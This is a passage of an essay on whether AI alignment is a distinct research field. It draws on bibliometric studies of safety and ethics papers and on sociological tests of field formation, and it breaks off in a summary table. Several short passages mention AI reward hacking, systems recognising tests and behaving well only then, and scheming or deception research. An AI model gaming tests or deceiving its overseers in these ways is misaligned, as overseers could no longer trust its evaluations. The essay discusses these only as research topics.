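People who call alignment pre-paradigmatic still assume that it is a field or could become one, but other critics question this. Some think the problem belongs to machine learning and safety engineering, which already have experts. Others think alignment is half of a larger subject whose other half is AI ethics, the study of discrimination, surveillance and other harms that AI systems do to people. Either view would weaken Yudkowsky's 2009 claim. The first implies that the eminent computer scientists were insiders all along, and the second that someone who knows only alignment is not fully an expert either.

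### Alignment as ordinary engineering

*AI Safety for Everyone* is the most thorough attempt to connect AI safety with older engineering. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two large indexes of academic papers for work that combined a term for AI, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word for a stage in a system's life, from design to deletion. They had found 2,666 papers when they ended the search on 1 November 2023, and they found 117 more by following up 11 influential ones. They kept 383 after discarding papers that were not mainly about AI, gave no clear safety reason for the work, or applied only to one narrow use.

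Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted these papers by the risk each one addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabeled training data that cause a classifier to fail. The smallest of the eight groups, "undesirable behavior", covered much of what Yudkowsky worried about, including agents that rewrite themselves or resist correction. It also contained the few papers on human extinction. They saw most of the rest as similar to work in older disciplines. Keeping a learning robot within limits resembles control theory, making a classifier dependable resembles reliability engineering, and defending it from attack resembles cybersecurity.

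Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's search made this result likely. "Robust" is a common word in statistics, so searching for it finds a lot of work on messy data. They acknowledge that the indexes also leave out the forums and most of the preprints where alignment researchers publish. The review therefore shows that much of AI safety continues older engineering, but it is weaker evidence about alignment in particular. Alignment researchers and other engineers may also have similar concerns without having the same expertise.

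In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) argues from the perspective of system safety, an engineering discipline that has dealt with dangerous software for decades. It treats safety as a property of a whole system, including the people who operate it and the organisation that runs it. A system can fail even when every part does its job. For example, NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander in 1999, probably because the jolt of the legs unfolding made the sensors report a touchdown and the software, as instructed, shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground.

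Dobbe was responding to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the work of 96 experts. He thinks the report concentrates too much on technical fixes, and that AI safety researchers confuse safety with the reliability of a model. In his view, working on the model alone can't make a system safe.

It is hard to hand alignment over to existing experts when they disagree about who counts as one. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh count work on robust classifiers as a continuation of safety engineering. Dobbe, who comes from safety engineering, thinks that much work of this kind misunderstands what safety is. By his definition, a person can spend a career making classifiers robust without ever analysing a hazard.

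In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini find a different difficulty with treating AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. On that view, safety engineering must have distinctive methods, and research counts as AI safety only as far as it applies them to AI. They point out that this rule excludes projects that aim to reduce harm by other means. For example, a proof about when an ideal agent would resist being switched off uses decision theory and no hazard analysis. They contrast this with a simpler rule, that a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI. That rule includes the proof, but it also includes an audit of a hiring program that rejects too many women, which most researchers would call AI ethics.

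### One subject with two histories

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) trace AI safety to Bostrom and Yudkowsky. In 2016 the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned some of their worries into five research problems, including reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward without doing what its designers wanted. AI ethics grew out of philosophy, the social study of technology, and evidence about systems already in use. In 2018, for instance, researchers showed that commercial face-analysis software made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men.

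Ethics researchers complain that talk of extinction takes money and attention away from people AI is already harming, while safety researchers complain that a demand for "justice" is hard to turn into a change in a model. Roytburg and Miller think the two sides complement each other, since both study how to make opaque systems understandable and how people can reliably supervise complex ones.

Chance can determine whether someone ends up in AI safety or AI ethics. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues imagine a computer science student who wants to work on the ethical side of technology. The student joins a club, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and takes a job at an AI company. If the student had joined a club that read about biased algorithms instead, they might have become an ethics researcher.

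Ahmed and colleagues describe AI safety around 2022, when a cryptocurrency billionaire's foundation was funding it heavily. They argue that forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions held it together as one "epistemic community", with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. They meant this partly as a warning about its influence. But such a community is also very close to a research field, so their account is better evidence against the boundary drawn around AI safety than against its being a field.

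### Who writes papers with whom

*Mind the Gap!* is mostly an attempt to measure this boundary. Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, though the 2025 papers from two of the largest, NeurIPS and ICML, were not yet available. They kept the 11,831 papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. This filter had let through many irrelevant papers in a trial, so they had a language model check the results, which left 6,442 papers.

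They labelled a paper "pure" safety if it matched only safety keywords, "pure" ethics if it matched only ethics keywords, and mixed otherwise. This gave 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 mixed ones. They labelled each author in the same way, based on all of that author's papers, and studied the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers. Just over half of these authors were mixed.

Next they linked every pair of authors who had written a paper together and measured homophily, the share of links that joined two people from the same side, whether safety or ethics. It was 83.1%. If people had chosen co-authors without regard to side, it would have been about half, because the two sides are of similar size.

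The 83.1% figure is less secure than it looks because a paper written by two people helps determine both of their labels. Someone with only two papers gets half of their label from each. Co-authors' labels will therefore tend to match even if nobody prefers to work with their own side. Roytburg and Miller checked the figure by shuffling the labels at random, which doesn't correct for this.

The definitions also make it impossible for a pure safety author and a pure ethics author to have written a paper together, because that paper would have to match only safety keywords and only ethics keywords. The 17% of links that cross the divide must therefore involve mixed authors, whom Roytburg and Miller presumably counted on whichever side they leaned towards. If so, the 83.1% of links within one side probably include many mixed authors too, and Roytburg and Miller are wrong to describe all of those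 links as collaborations between people who work exclusively on safety or on ethics.

Their other network, which links papers that share an author, is better evidence because each paper's label comes only from its own words. In this network, 71.2% of links connect papers on the same side. That is well above half, so the divide is real, but narrower than the headline figure suggests.

Roytburg and Miller also measured the distance between authors in co-authorship steps. If Ana has written with Ben, and Ben with Chloe, then Ana and Chloe are two steps apart. The shortest path between two authors is the one with the fewest steps, and a person on many of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors is a bridge.

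| Measure | Actual network | Labels shuffled at random |
|---|---|---|
| Safety–ethics shortest paths that run through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| The same for the top 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Safety–ethics pairs within five steps of each other | 16.9% | 21.5% |

A study of co-authorship between AI safety and AI ethics concludes that contact between the fields depends on a few people and would collapse without them. But when the "safety" and "ethics" labels are assigned at random, the same people lie on almost as many of the paths between the two groups. Prolific authors hold most co-author networks together, so their role here is only weak evidence about how safety and ethics relate.

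The last row is more informative, since safety and ethics authors are further apart than they would be by chance. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors are within five steps of each other, and an ethics researcher is slightly more likely to be that close to a randomly chosen safety researcher than to another ethics researcher. At seven steps, the gap between cross-field and same-field pairs is no longer statistically significant.

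The divide looks wider in what the papers discuss. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, had a language model score 3,555 safety and ethics papers on how seriously they engaged with the other field and how far they combined the two. They classified 95.4% as "disengagement". About 60% of safety papers and 75% of ethics papers never referred to the other field. Only 59 papers did well on both measures. These often concerned values, where ethics researchers ask whose values a system should follow and safety researchers ask how to make it follow them. None of the 59 dealt with technical robustness.

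The 95.4% figure is hard to judge without a comparison. Most papers on heart surgery don't discuss the views of lung surgeons, and people don't usually see that as a sign of a schism. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want the two sides to work together on shared problems but doubt that a full merger would be wise, because separate communities can pursue different ideas.

### What the two sides study

In *Whose Safety?* (2026), Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro examined whether the growth of AI safety had helped research on harm to Black people. They used language models to classify 69,290 papers published at ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. In 2025, safety papers outnumbered ethics papers for the first time, by 1,282 to 1,213.

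The two groups used very different methods. About 38% of safety papers examined the inside of a model, compared with 2% of ethics papers. 1% of safety papers included a study of people, compared with 10% of ethics papers. Harm to people or social groups appeared in 11% of safety abstracts and 78% of ethics abstracts. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 8 mentioned race and none named Black communities.

Some of this follows from the definitions. Silva and Oduro usually classed work on social bias as ethics, as they acknowledge, and they didn't count catastrophic risk or generic "harmful content" as harm to people. A paper on preventing a disaster that would kill millions could therefore fall outside the 11%.

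Their best evidence that this is a single subject doesn't depend on these choices. Several papers found that methods for removing toxic language from a model's output, and even alignment training itself, could harm speakers of African American English. These are safety methods, but the researchers who found the harm described it as an ethics problem. Of 254 papers that focused on race, only 3 described racial harm in safety terms. The people who build a safeguard and the people who discover whom it hurts are studying the same thing, and the builders need those findings.

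Silva and Oduro also report that agent foundations, the line of work closest to Friendly AI, fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. They write that it "almost disappeared", but the number of agent foundations papers at these conferences stayed small while the number of other safety papers grew. The 2020 figure represents 6 of only 34 papers, so one more or fewer would have moved it by three percentage points. The 2025 figure represents about 8 of 1,282. The growth in other safety work means that the average safety paper now looks much more like ordinary machine learning.

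Comparing the two studies also helps the case for absorption. Silva and Oduro matched thousands of their papers with those in *Mind the Gap!*. They classed 81% of Roytburg and Miller's ethics papers as ethics, but only 27% of the safety papers as safety. They classed most of the remaining safety papers as work on reliability or as general machine learning. Some disagreement was inevitable because they had deliberately defined safety narrowly. Still, the two teams roughly agreed on the boundary of AI ethics, but not on the boundary between safety and the rest of machine learning.

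### The reply: systems more capable than their overseers

People who want a separate field can accept all of this overlap. They argue that nobody has had to supervise a system more capable than its overseers, and that existing fields don't teach the skills or standards of evidence for doing it.

If a chemical plant has two independent safety valves, and each fails one time in a thousand when needed, both will fail together about one time in a million. This calculation is useless if something inside the plant is looking for a way past both valves at once. Testing has a similar problem. A capable AI system might behave well because it has recognised a test, whereas a bridge carries the same weight whether or not an inspector is watching. Someone refereeing an alignment paper, unlike someone refereeing a paper about bridges, therefore has to ask whether the system could have passed for the wrong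 reasons.

Security engineers study intelligent opponents too, but they can usually understand an attack once they find it, whereas people supervising an AI much more capable than they are might approve a harmful plan because they couldn't follow it. Dobbe partly accepts this argument. He agrees with the *International AI Safety Report* that general-purpose AI poses unusual difficulties, because it has so many uses, its developers don't understand how it works, and it increasingly acts by itself.

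The argument makes a good case for a specialty, but probably a small one. In Silva and Oduro's classification, the topics most directly about overseeing or outwitting a more capable system account for 169 papers, just under 8% of the safety total. These topics are scalable oversight (113 papers), agent foundations (37), scheming and deception (14), deliberately misaligned "model organisms" (3), and control (2), which aims to keep even a misaligned system from doing harm. The true share is surely higher, since conference counts miss much of this work and some interpretability research has the same purpose. But most of the other authors could work in an ordinary machine-learning department without learning new methods.

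Researchers with a distinct skill also don't have to work apart from everyone else. Anaesthetists know things that surgeons don't, but they work in the same operating theatre. Alignment researchers may need psychologists in particular, because human oversight depends on what people do when an AI explains itself to them. Researchers in explainable AI spent years building tools to show why a model had made a decision, assuming this would help people make better decisions. Experiments later found that explanations could make people rely on the model too much.

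In *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues warn that AI safety could repeat this mistake. They surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17. Researchers with technical backgrounds tended to value studies of people less and to collaborate less across disciplines. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference meant to bring safety and ethics together, so the rest of the field may be more divided than their sample.

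### A specialty or a clique

Insularity alone doesn't show whether this group is a specialty or a clique. Experts talk mostly to each other because few other people can follow them, and members of a clique do it because they like the company. The difference is whether newcomers find it hard to get in because there is a lot to learn or because they have to know the right people.

AI safety has both kinds of barrier, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Safety researchers had sensible reasons to build their own institutions. Until recently most academics thought alignment was "very fringe", in the words of David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal. Universities couldn't afford to train the largest models, and even a fast conference takes about three months to publish a paper.

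Other habits are harder to justify. Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish at machine-learning conferences, and a common answer was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. To join the Alignment Forum, people have to earn existing members' trust, and a job in alignment isn't enough. Much of the money comes from a few donors with similar views. The largest, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given over $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024. It is also the main funder of Transformer, which disclosed this in the article.

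A better sign of a clique is that its members miss things researchers in neighbouring fields already know. Researchers in language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability keep rediscovering old methods. Another group of researchers compared studies of "scheming" AI with attempts fifty years ago to teach language to apes. They noted that a small, overlapping set of authors, who already expected AI to become dangerous, had written most of the papers that reported such behaviour. That is a good reason for people without that expectation to repeat the experiments, though it doesn't make the findings false.

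Neither description fits everyone who works on AI safety. All of Silva and Oduro's safety papers passed review at conferences that alignment organisations don't run, and 97% of them appeared at general machine-learning or language-processing conferences. The researchers who wrote them are hardly cut off from computer science, though most seem cut off from ethics. The complaints about shared donors, shared houses and private vetting apply mainly to the much smaller circle around the forums and non-profits. Most of the people who study systems beyond human oversight probably belong to that circle. If so, the researchers with the best claim to a separate specialty are also the ones who most resemble a clique, and an outsider will struggle to tell which of their shared beliefs come from expertise rather than social ties.

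## Tests for whether a subject has become a research field

Since the 1960s, sociologists and historians of science have tried to define when a group of researchers becomes a field. They have proposed signs that an outsider can check without understanding the research, such as who talks to whom, who gets paid and who writes papers together. They found most of these signs by studying subjects that succeeded, such as molecular biology and string theory. The signs are therefore less useful for detecting failure than for describing success, and a group that was wrong about everything might still show many of them.

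### Who talks to whom

Derek de Solla Price, a physicist who became a historian of science, noticed that the leading scientists in a specialty rarely wait for journals to publish each other's work. They send each other drafts, visit each other's laboratories and meet at the same small conferences. In 1963 he called such a group an "invisible college", a name he borrowed from the circle around the chemist Robert Boyle in the 1640s. He expected one to have about a hundred members, because a person can't keep up with the work of many more than that.

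The sociologist Diana Crane tested the idea on mathematicians who worked on finite groups and on rural sociologists who studied how farmers take up new methods. She asked the rural sociologists whom they talked to about current research, whom they had written papers with and whose work had influenced their choice of problems. Most had close ties to only a few others, but nearly everyone was linked, directly or through a colleague, to a handful of very productive people, so news could travel through the whole group. One reviewer of her 1972 book complained that she had written almost nothing about what either group had discovered.

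Conversations between specialists matter because papers leave things out. In 1974 the sociologist Harry Collins used this idea of specialists as a "social circle" to study laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of gas laser. He found nobody who had built a working laser from published articles alone. Those who succeeded had all been in touch with someone whose laser already worked. These conversations clearly passed on knowledge, which anyone could check by testing whether the new laser worked.

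Alignment researchers pass this test easily. About 80 people posted on the Alignment Forum in one half of 2022, which is close to the size Price had in mind, and they also meet at workshops. But Piazzi Smyth's American followers would have passed too, because by the 1880s they had an institute and a magazine for discussing measurements of the Great Pyramid. Passing the test therefore doesn't show that a group's results are sound, and few results in alignment are as easy to check as whether a laser works.

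### Mullins's stages and the phage group

The American sociologist Nicholas Mullins described four stages by which an informal circle becomes a permanent specialty, as set out in Harvey's *Social Research Glossary* (2012). In the first stage, two or more established scientists have come to see a problem in the same new way, though they may never have spoken to each other. In the network stage, they discuss their work regularly, in pairs and threes that keep changing. In the cluster stage, three or more researchers with doctorates gather with their students at one or a few institutions, and people inside and outside the group start to call it by a name. In the specialty stage, the students have taken jobs elsewhere and there is a "regular process for training and recruitment" into posts dedicated to the subject.

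Mullins thought most groups never get that far. To succeed, a group needs a research programme, money, somewhere to train students and someone to organise the others.

He based the model on the phage group, whose members studied viruses that infect bacteria to find out how genes work. Max Delbrück, a physicist who had moved into biology, met the microbiologist Salvador Luria at the end of 1940. Luria later recalled, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1993), that they were probably the only two people studying these viruses with that aim. Alfred Hershey soon joined them. In 1944 Delbrück persuaded his colleagues to work on the same seven viruses and the same strain of bacteria so they could compare results between laboratories.

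Delbrück also saw that he would not get enough students through the usual routes to keep up the momentum. In 1945 he started a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor, New York, which ran for 26 successive years, according to the National Academies Press memoir *Max Ludwig Henning Delbrück*. He then became a professor at the California Institute of Technology, which became the group's other centre. Up to 1953, according to the memoir, about as many recruits came from the physical sciences as from biology. By then Hershey and Martha Chase had shown that a virus injects mainly DNA into its host, and James Watson, a former student of Luria's, had worked out the structure of DNA with Francis Crick.

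Harvey is critical of Mullins's model. People only identified "the phage group" afterwards, so Mullins was explaining the rise of a group he already knew had succeeded. Its membership also changed so quickly that it hardly had a stable core. Harvey thinks the tidy stages obscure a deliberate plan by Delbrück and a few other physicists, who decided in the early 1930s to move into biology and then recruited for it. Harvey also thinks Mullins got the history of the Chicago sociologists badly wrong when he applied the same stages to American sociology, because he grouped people to fit the scheme.

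Alignment fits easily into this scheme. The Singularity Institute around 2010 looks like a cluster, with several researchers in one place, visiting fellows and a name for their subject. Today's fellowships and the jobs they lead to provide regular training and recruitment, so alignment counts as a specialty. MATS resembles Delbrück's summer course in that both take people from other subjects and quickly turn them into researchers. But Delbrück's students all learned the same techniques on the same organisms and could check one another's results, whereas an alignment fellow mostly learns the methods of one mentor.

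Mullins's test also depends very little on the quality of the training. Around 1900 the United States had about twenty homeopathic medical schools, whose graduates went into homeopathic practices and hospitals. Homeopathy would have reached the test's specialty stage even though many of its remedies were so dilute that they contained none of the active ingredient.

### Whether people can make a career of it

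In the nineteenth century, people in several countries had ideas for an experimental science of the mind, but it first grew into a lasting subject in Germany. Ben-David and Collins (1966), in *Social factors in the origins of a new science*, compared Germany with France, Britain and the United States and explained the difference mainly by jobs. (This Collins is Randall Collins, who did not study the lasers.)

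In Germany in the 1870s, physiology had more standing among scientists than philosophy but fewer openings, because young men had recently filled most of its professorships and would keep them for decades. Wilhelm Wundt, who had trained in medicine and physiology, took a chair of philosophy at Leipzig in 1875 and soon opened a laboratory there. He applied the experimental methods that had given physiologists their standing to philosophers' questions about perception and thought. Ben-David and Collins called this "role hybridization". Once Wundt had such a post, his students could hope for one too, and many of them later founded their own laboratories. In London, Francis Galton also ran ingenious experiments on the mind, but he lived on private means and had no post to pass on to a successor.

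Historians have questioned parts of this account. German experimental psychologists went on competing for philosophy chairs for decades, and in 1913 more than a hundred philosophers signed a petition to keep them out. Wundt didn't want psychology to leave philosophy, and Germany had no national degree in psychology until 1941. The account better explains how experimental psychology began to grow than how it became independent.

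Many alignment researchers came from other fields and kept their old methods, as Wundt did. Economists bring the theory of incentives, and physicists bring statistical mechanics. Alignment also has good salaried posts, but most are at companies and at non-profits that depend on a few donors, and fellowships produce far more trainees than there are jobs. A student who starts a doctorate on alignment today can reasonably hope for a career in it but can't count on one. Alignment still does much better on this test than it did in 2009, when a career in it meant working for the Singularity Institute.

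Whether people are paid to study a subject is a poor guide to how much they know about it, because employers and donors may want something other than the truth. AI companies have commercial reasons to employ people who make their products work as intended, even if nothing those people learn applies to superintelligent systems.

### Organising a movement

In *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* (2005), the sociologists Scott Frickel and Neil Gross argued that new fields grow much as political movements do. By their definition, a scientific or intellectual movement is a temporary, organised, collective attempt to change what researchers in some area think or do, despite resistance from people who prefer the status quo. They proposed four conditions that help such a movement: high-status people have complaints about the subject's direction; the movement can get money, jobs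 and prestige; it has places where members regularly meet possible recruits; and it describes its ideas in terms that matter to people in neighbouring fields.

MIRI knew about this theory. In July 2014, Muehlhauser interviewed Frickel for MIRI's website (*Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*) and asked who might use such research to solve practical problems. Frickel said the most obvious customers were experts who wanted to change the direction of their own field. He thought it was "largely mistaken" to believe that the best new ideas drive science. In his view, new ideas succeed when their champions build networks and alliances, and evidence is necessary but not enough.

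Alignment fits the four conditions closely. Stuart Russell complained about how researchers in his own subject defined its goals. Open Philanthropy provided money. Student clubs, forums and fellowships brought members together with possible recruits. MIRI changed "Friendly AI" to "aligned AI" a few months after the interview. There is no sign that Frickel's theory prompted this, but it was the kind of reframing he and Gross had described. Machine-learning researchers who had no interest in Friendliness could see why someone might want a system to do what its users intend.

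This explains how alignment became respectable, but the same could have happened in much the same way if its warnings were false. Frickel's example in the interview was the campaign against climate science, which he thought had organised before the scientists did and had been very successful at blocking policy. He admitted that the theory rested largely on case studies, which can't show how often well-organised movements fail. He wanted researchers to collect examples of movements systematically across disciplines and over long periods, and was still looking for a way to do it.

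Gieryn (1983) gives a more general reason for caution. He noted that features philosophers and sociologists had proposed as marks of science also appeared in activities that nobody calls scientific. One example was phrenology, which claimed to read character from the shape of the skull. Phrenologists in nineteenth-century Edinburgh had a society, a journal and large audiences, and they argued with anatomists over which group was scientific. Gieryn called such efforts to decide who is inside science "boundary-work". Yudkowsky was doing boundary-work when he described the AAAI panelists as scientists from outside his field, and so was Hanson when he replied that Yudkowsky had no right to place them outside it.

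### Ideas that spread like infections

Other researchers have looked for tests that use numbers instead of case histories. *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields* (Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues, 2008) adapts a standard epidemic model to count the authors in six new fields. The model divides people into four groups: those who might take up an idea, those who have met it and are still learning, those who publish on it, and those who have stopped. People who publish pass the idea on to others at a certain rate, and newcomers publish after an average training time.

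The model's reproductive number is the average number of newcomers an active researcher recruits while plenty of potential recruits remain. It equals the yearly rate of effective contacts multiplied by the number of years a researcher stays active. Researchers on cosmic strings, hypothetical flaws in space left over from the early universe, made about 4.45 effective contacts a year and stayed active for about 0.58 years, so each recruited about 2.6 others. If the number is below 1, a field shrinks unless people arrive some other way.

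All six fields scored above 1, from 1.9 for prions, the misfolded proteins that cause mad cow disease, to 64 for cosmic inflation, the theory that the universe expanded enormously in its first instant. Training took between 1.4 and 5 years. The model matched the growth curves closely, but the match is not very impressive, because the model has five adjustable rates and four adjustable starting numbers, and the curves are smooth lines that only go up. For quantum computing, Bettencourt and colleagues also had to assume that the pool of possible recruits began to grow only in 1990.

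In an epidemic model of this kind, a subject that grows at a steady rate *r* has a reproductive number of (1 + *r* × training time) × (1 + *r* × active time). For alignment, the 21% yearly growth in technical staff corresponds to *r* = 0.19. If newcomers train for two years and then stay active for five, the number is 1.38 × 1.95, or about 2.7. This figure is rough, because the two durations are guesses and some people are drawn in by a grant or a news story rather than recruited by a researcher. But any plausible guess puts alignment above 1 and in the same range as most of the six fields.

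A mistaken idea can also have a high reproductive number. Cosmic strings, for example, were for years the main rival to inflation as an explanation of how galaxies began. Measurements of the radiation left over from the Big Bang then favoured inflation. Physicists working on cosmic strings had recruited successfully and published in good journals, but they were wrong about the main thing they were trying to explain. Their subject was still a good field, because their predictions were clear enough for astronomers to test.

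Bettencourt and colleagues also compared the number of new papers each year with the number of new authors. In quantum computing, papers at first grew in proportion to authors. From about 1994, when Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm for factoring large numbers quickly, papers grew faster, and doubling the new authors meant about 2.6 times as many papers. For prions, it meant only 1.7 times as many. The researchers took falling output per newcomer as a sign that a subject is running out of opportunities. However, medical papers also tend to have longer author lists, and doubling the new authors in H5N1 bird flu research less than doubled the papers even while the subject was booming.

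### When co-authors join into one network

Bettencourt and Kaiser (2008), in *The dynamics of scientific discovery*, tried a test that reveals more about how people work together. They mapped the network of co-authors in each field. A new subject usually consists of small, separate groups. As researchers come to share concepts and techniques, they can work across groups, until most authors are connected in a single network. Bettencourt and Kaiser thought a topic becomes a field at this point.

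Before that happens, the co-author network usually gets denser. The number of links grows roughly as the number of authors raised to a power called the densification exponent. Suppose a field grows from 100 authors to 1,000 while the links between co-authors grow from 150 to 3,000. Authors have multiplied by 10 and links by 20, so the exponent is log 20 / log 10, or about 1.3. Links per author have doubled from 1.5 to 3. An exponent of 1 would mean that links per author stayed the same as the field grew.

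*Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition* (Bettencourt and Kaiser, 2015) later covered nine fields, all of which passed, and calculated how many authors each had when its network joined up. The table also includes cold fusion, from the 2008 study.

| Field | Densification exponent | Authors when the network joined up |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmic inflation | 1.38 | 114 |
| String theory | 1.36 | 915 |
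| Nanotechnology | 1.36 | 1,460 |
| Sustainability science | 1.27 | 6,285 |
| Quantum computing | 1.22 | 171 |
| Cosmic strings | 1.21 | 228 |
| Carbon nanotubes | 1.17 | 157 |
| Scrapie and prions | 1.12 | 61 |
| H5N1 bird flu | 1.05 | 18 |
| Cold fusion | 0.99 | Never |

Bird flu has a low score because public alarm drove the research. Bettencourt and Kaiser suggested in 2008 that bird flu research might not yet have ideas or techniques that distinguished it from other flu research. Quantum computing didn't get denser until the mid-1990s, when it acquired a common framework. That precedent is encouraging for people who call alignment pre-paradigmatic, because it shows that a subject can have scattered researchers for twenty years and still become a field.

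The 2015 paper also claims that all nine networks joined up in the same mathematical way, much as different liquids boil at different temperatures but behave alike close to the boiling point. As it joined up, each network looked like a chain of tight groups, with a few people connecting each group to the next. Bettencourt and Kaiser call the evidence for this "suggestive", and their estimates have wide margins of error.

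They also have a less flattering explanation for why so many fields pass. Young scientists now spend a few years in one laboratory after their doctorate, then move to another, and they write papers in both. These moves would connect authors in almost any subject. Physicists moved more often than medical researchers, which might be why physicists' networks got denser faster.

An even simpler way to get a high exponent is for teams to get larger. A paper with four authors creates 6 links, and a paper with seven creates 21. If a subject goes from 25 separate teams of four to 143 separate teams of seven, it grows from 100 authors and 150 links to about 1,000 authors and 3,000 links. These are the numbers from the worked example, so the exponent is again 1.3, but no team has worked with another. Anyone who uses the exponent therefore also has to check the size of the largest connected piece, which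 here would hold 7 of about 1,000 authors.

### How cold fusion fared

In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature, which became known as cold fusion. Hundreds of researchers tried to reproduce the result, and most of the careful ones found nothing. Bettencourt and Kaiser counted 871 publications on the subject by 1,637 authors between 1980 and 2005, but the number of collaboration links per author stayed flat and the collaborations never joined into one large network. The journal version, *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks* (Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur, 2009), concluded that "pathological" fields seem never to make this transition.

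The researchers had studied only one pathological field, cold fusion. Its size doesn't explain why it failed the test, since bird flu had fewer authors in their data and passed. But sustainability science's network was still in separate pieces at 1,637 authors and joined up only at 6,285, so cold fusion's flat exponent is stronger evidence than its divided network. Researchers would need to test the method on a dozen failed subjects, such as parapsychology, to know how reliably it identifies them.

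Bettencourt and Kaiser accept that passing this test is probably necessary for a successful field but not sufficient. An entire large preprint archive, or all the patents in the United States, can go through the same change without being a single field. *Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity* (2018) divided more than 189,000 articles into fields of many sizes and found the same transition in a large number of them. If nearly everything passes, an outsider learns very little from a pass, and only a failure is informative.

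The result also depends on the search used to find papers. The 2008 study found 25,464 authors on carbon nanotubes up to 2005, but the 2015 study found only 4,190 up to 2011. For bird flu, the number rose from 1,281 in the first study to 66,629 in the second. Each subject's exponent was the same in both studies, which could mean either that the exponent is robust to changes in the search or that the tables contain a mistake.

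This matters a lot for alignment because researchers disagree about which papers belong to it. *Mind the Gap!* measured how far apart safety and ethics authors are in one network, but that doesn't give an exponent for alignment. To estimate one, someone could take the 2,328 safety papers from the three main conferences, count authors and links year by year, and repeat the count without red-teaming, without interpretability and with forum posts added. They should also leave out papers with very long author lists, since one 30-author review creates 435 links.

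Ackermann (2006), in *Indicators of Failed Information Epidemics in the Scientific Journal Literature*, counted papers on cold fusion over time and compared them with papers on polywater, a supposed new form of water that turned out to be ordinary water with impurities. Both subjects had founding papers, a rush of authors and contributions from several disciplines, so none of these shows that a subject is sound. Publications on polywater rose from 20 in 1968 to 132 in 1970, then fell to 5 in 1974. Publications on cold fusion peaked at 320 in 1990 and were down to 20 in 2001.

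The number of safety papers at the main machine-learning conferences has increased every year since 2019, so alignment has already lasted longer than either boom. This is some evidence that it isn't a fad of the same kind. But those booms ended because other people repeated the experiments and could not get the result. Nobody has yet been able to test a theory of superintelligent AI on an actual superintelligent AI, so researchers could keep publishing papers on a mistaken theory for much longer.

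### How much researchers agree

Kuhn thought that researchers in a mature science agree on the essentials, so measuring agreement looks like the most direct test of maturity. *The Hierarchy of the sciences* (Cole, 1983) brings together seven years of comparisons by the American sociologist Stephen Cole, who wanted to find out whether natural scientists agree more than social scientists do.

Cole's main idea was to separate a subject's core from its research frontier. The core is the small set of theories, methods and results that nearly everyone in the subject accepts as true and important. The frontier is everything researchers are producing now, most of which later researchers will ignore. People who call physics solid and sociology shaky are usually comparing the core of physics with the frontier of sociology.

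Cole found little agreement at the research frontier in any discipline. In an experiment he ran with colleagues, new reviewers judged 150 grant applications in physics, chemistry and economics that the US National Science Foundation had already decided on, half of which it had funded. The new reviewers' ratings would have reversed about a quarter of the decisions, whereas tossing coins would have reversed half. So the reviewers agreed to some extent, but an applicant's success depended heavily on who read the application. The physical scientists did not clearly agree with one another more than the economists did.

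In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, sent 166 submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed on 43 of them, or 26%. If the committees had accepted the same proportion of papers at random, they would have disagreed on 35%.

The overview *Hard and soft science* reports that Cole found no significant difference between the sciences on most of his measures, but that their textbooks did differ. Physics and chemistry textbooks relied on much older work and changed less over time, while sociology textbooks relied on recent studies. Later researchers used computers to compare the wording and form of very large numbers of papers, and found more agreement in the natural sciences than Cole did. He may therefore have overstated how alike the sciences are, but nobody has shown that researchers at the frontier of any science agree with one another.

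This weakens one common argument that alignment is immature. When Soares pointed out that leading researchers work in different directions and don't build on each other, he was describing the frontier, and the same might be largely true of the most original chemists. The reader who asked what they would all put in an elementary textbook had a better test, because that question concerned the field's core. Someone could run the test by comparing the reading lists of rival training programmes, or by asking fifty researchers from different schools to name the ten results every newcomer should know. If each school's list contained mostly its own work, alignment would have several small cores instead of one.

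The frontier test would also be easy to run. The AI Security Institute's reviewers chose 60 of 101 full proposals for the Alignment Project. A second panel that picked 60 at random would disagree with the reviewers on about 48% of the 101 proposals. If a second panel of specialists disagreed on about a quarter, alignment reviewers would be agreeing roughly as well as the physicists and economists in Cole's experiment.

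High agreement among researchers would not prove much by itself. Members of a strict sect also agree on a great deal, partly because those who stop believing leave. Agreement is better evidence when researchers began by disagreeing and an experiment or a proof changed their minds, or when people with no stake in the subject check its central claims and accept them.

### The tests side by side

The table shows how alignment does on each test. "Open" means the test needs a measurement of alignment that is not yet settled.

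| Test | What it measures | Threshold | How alignment does | How a field without knowledge could pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible college | Whether leading researchers share work directly | None; about 100 people is typical | Passes | Believers in a mistaken idea also write to each other |
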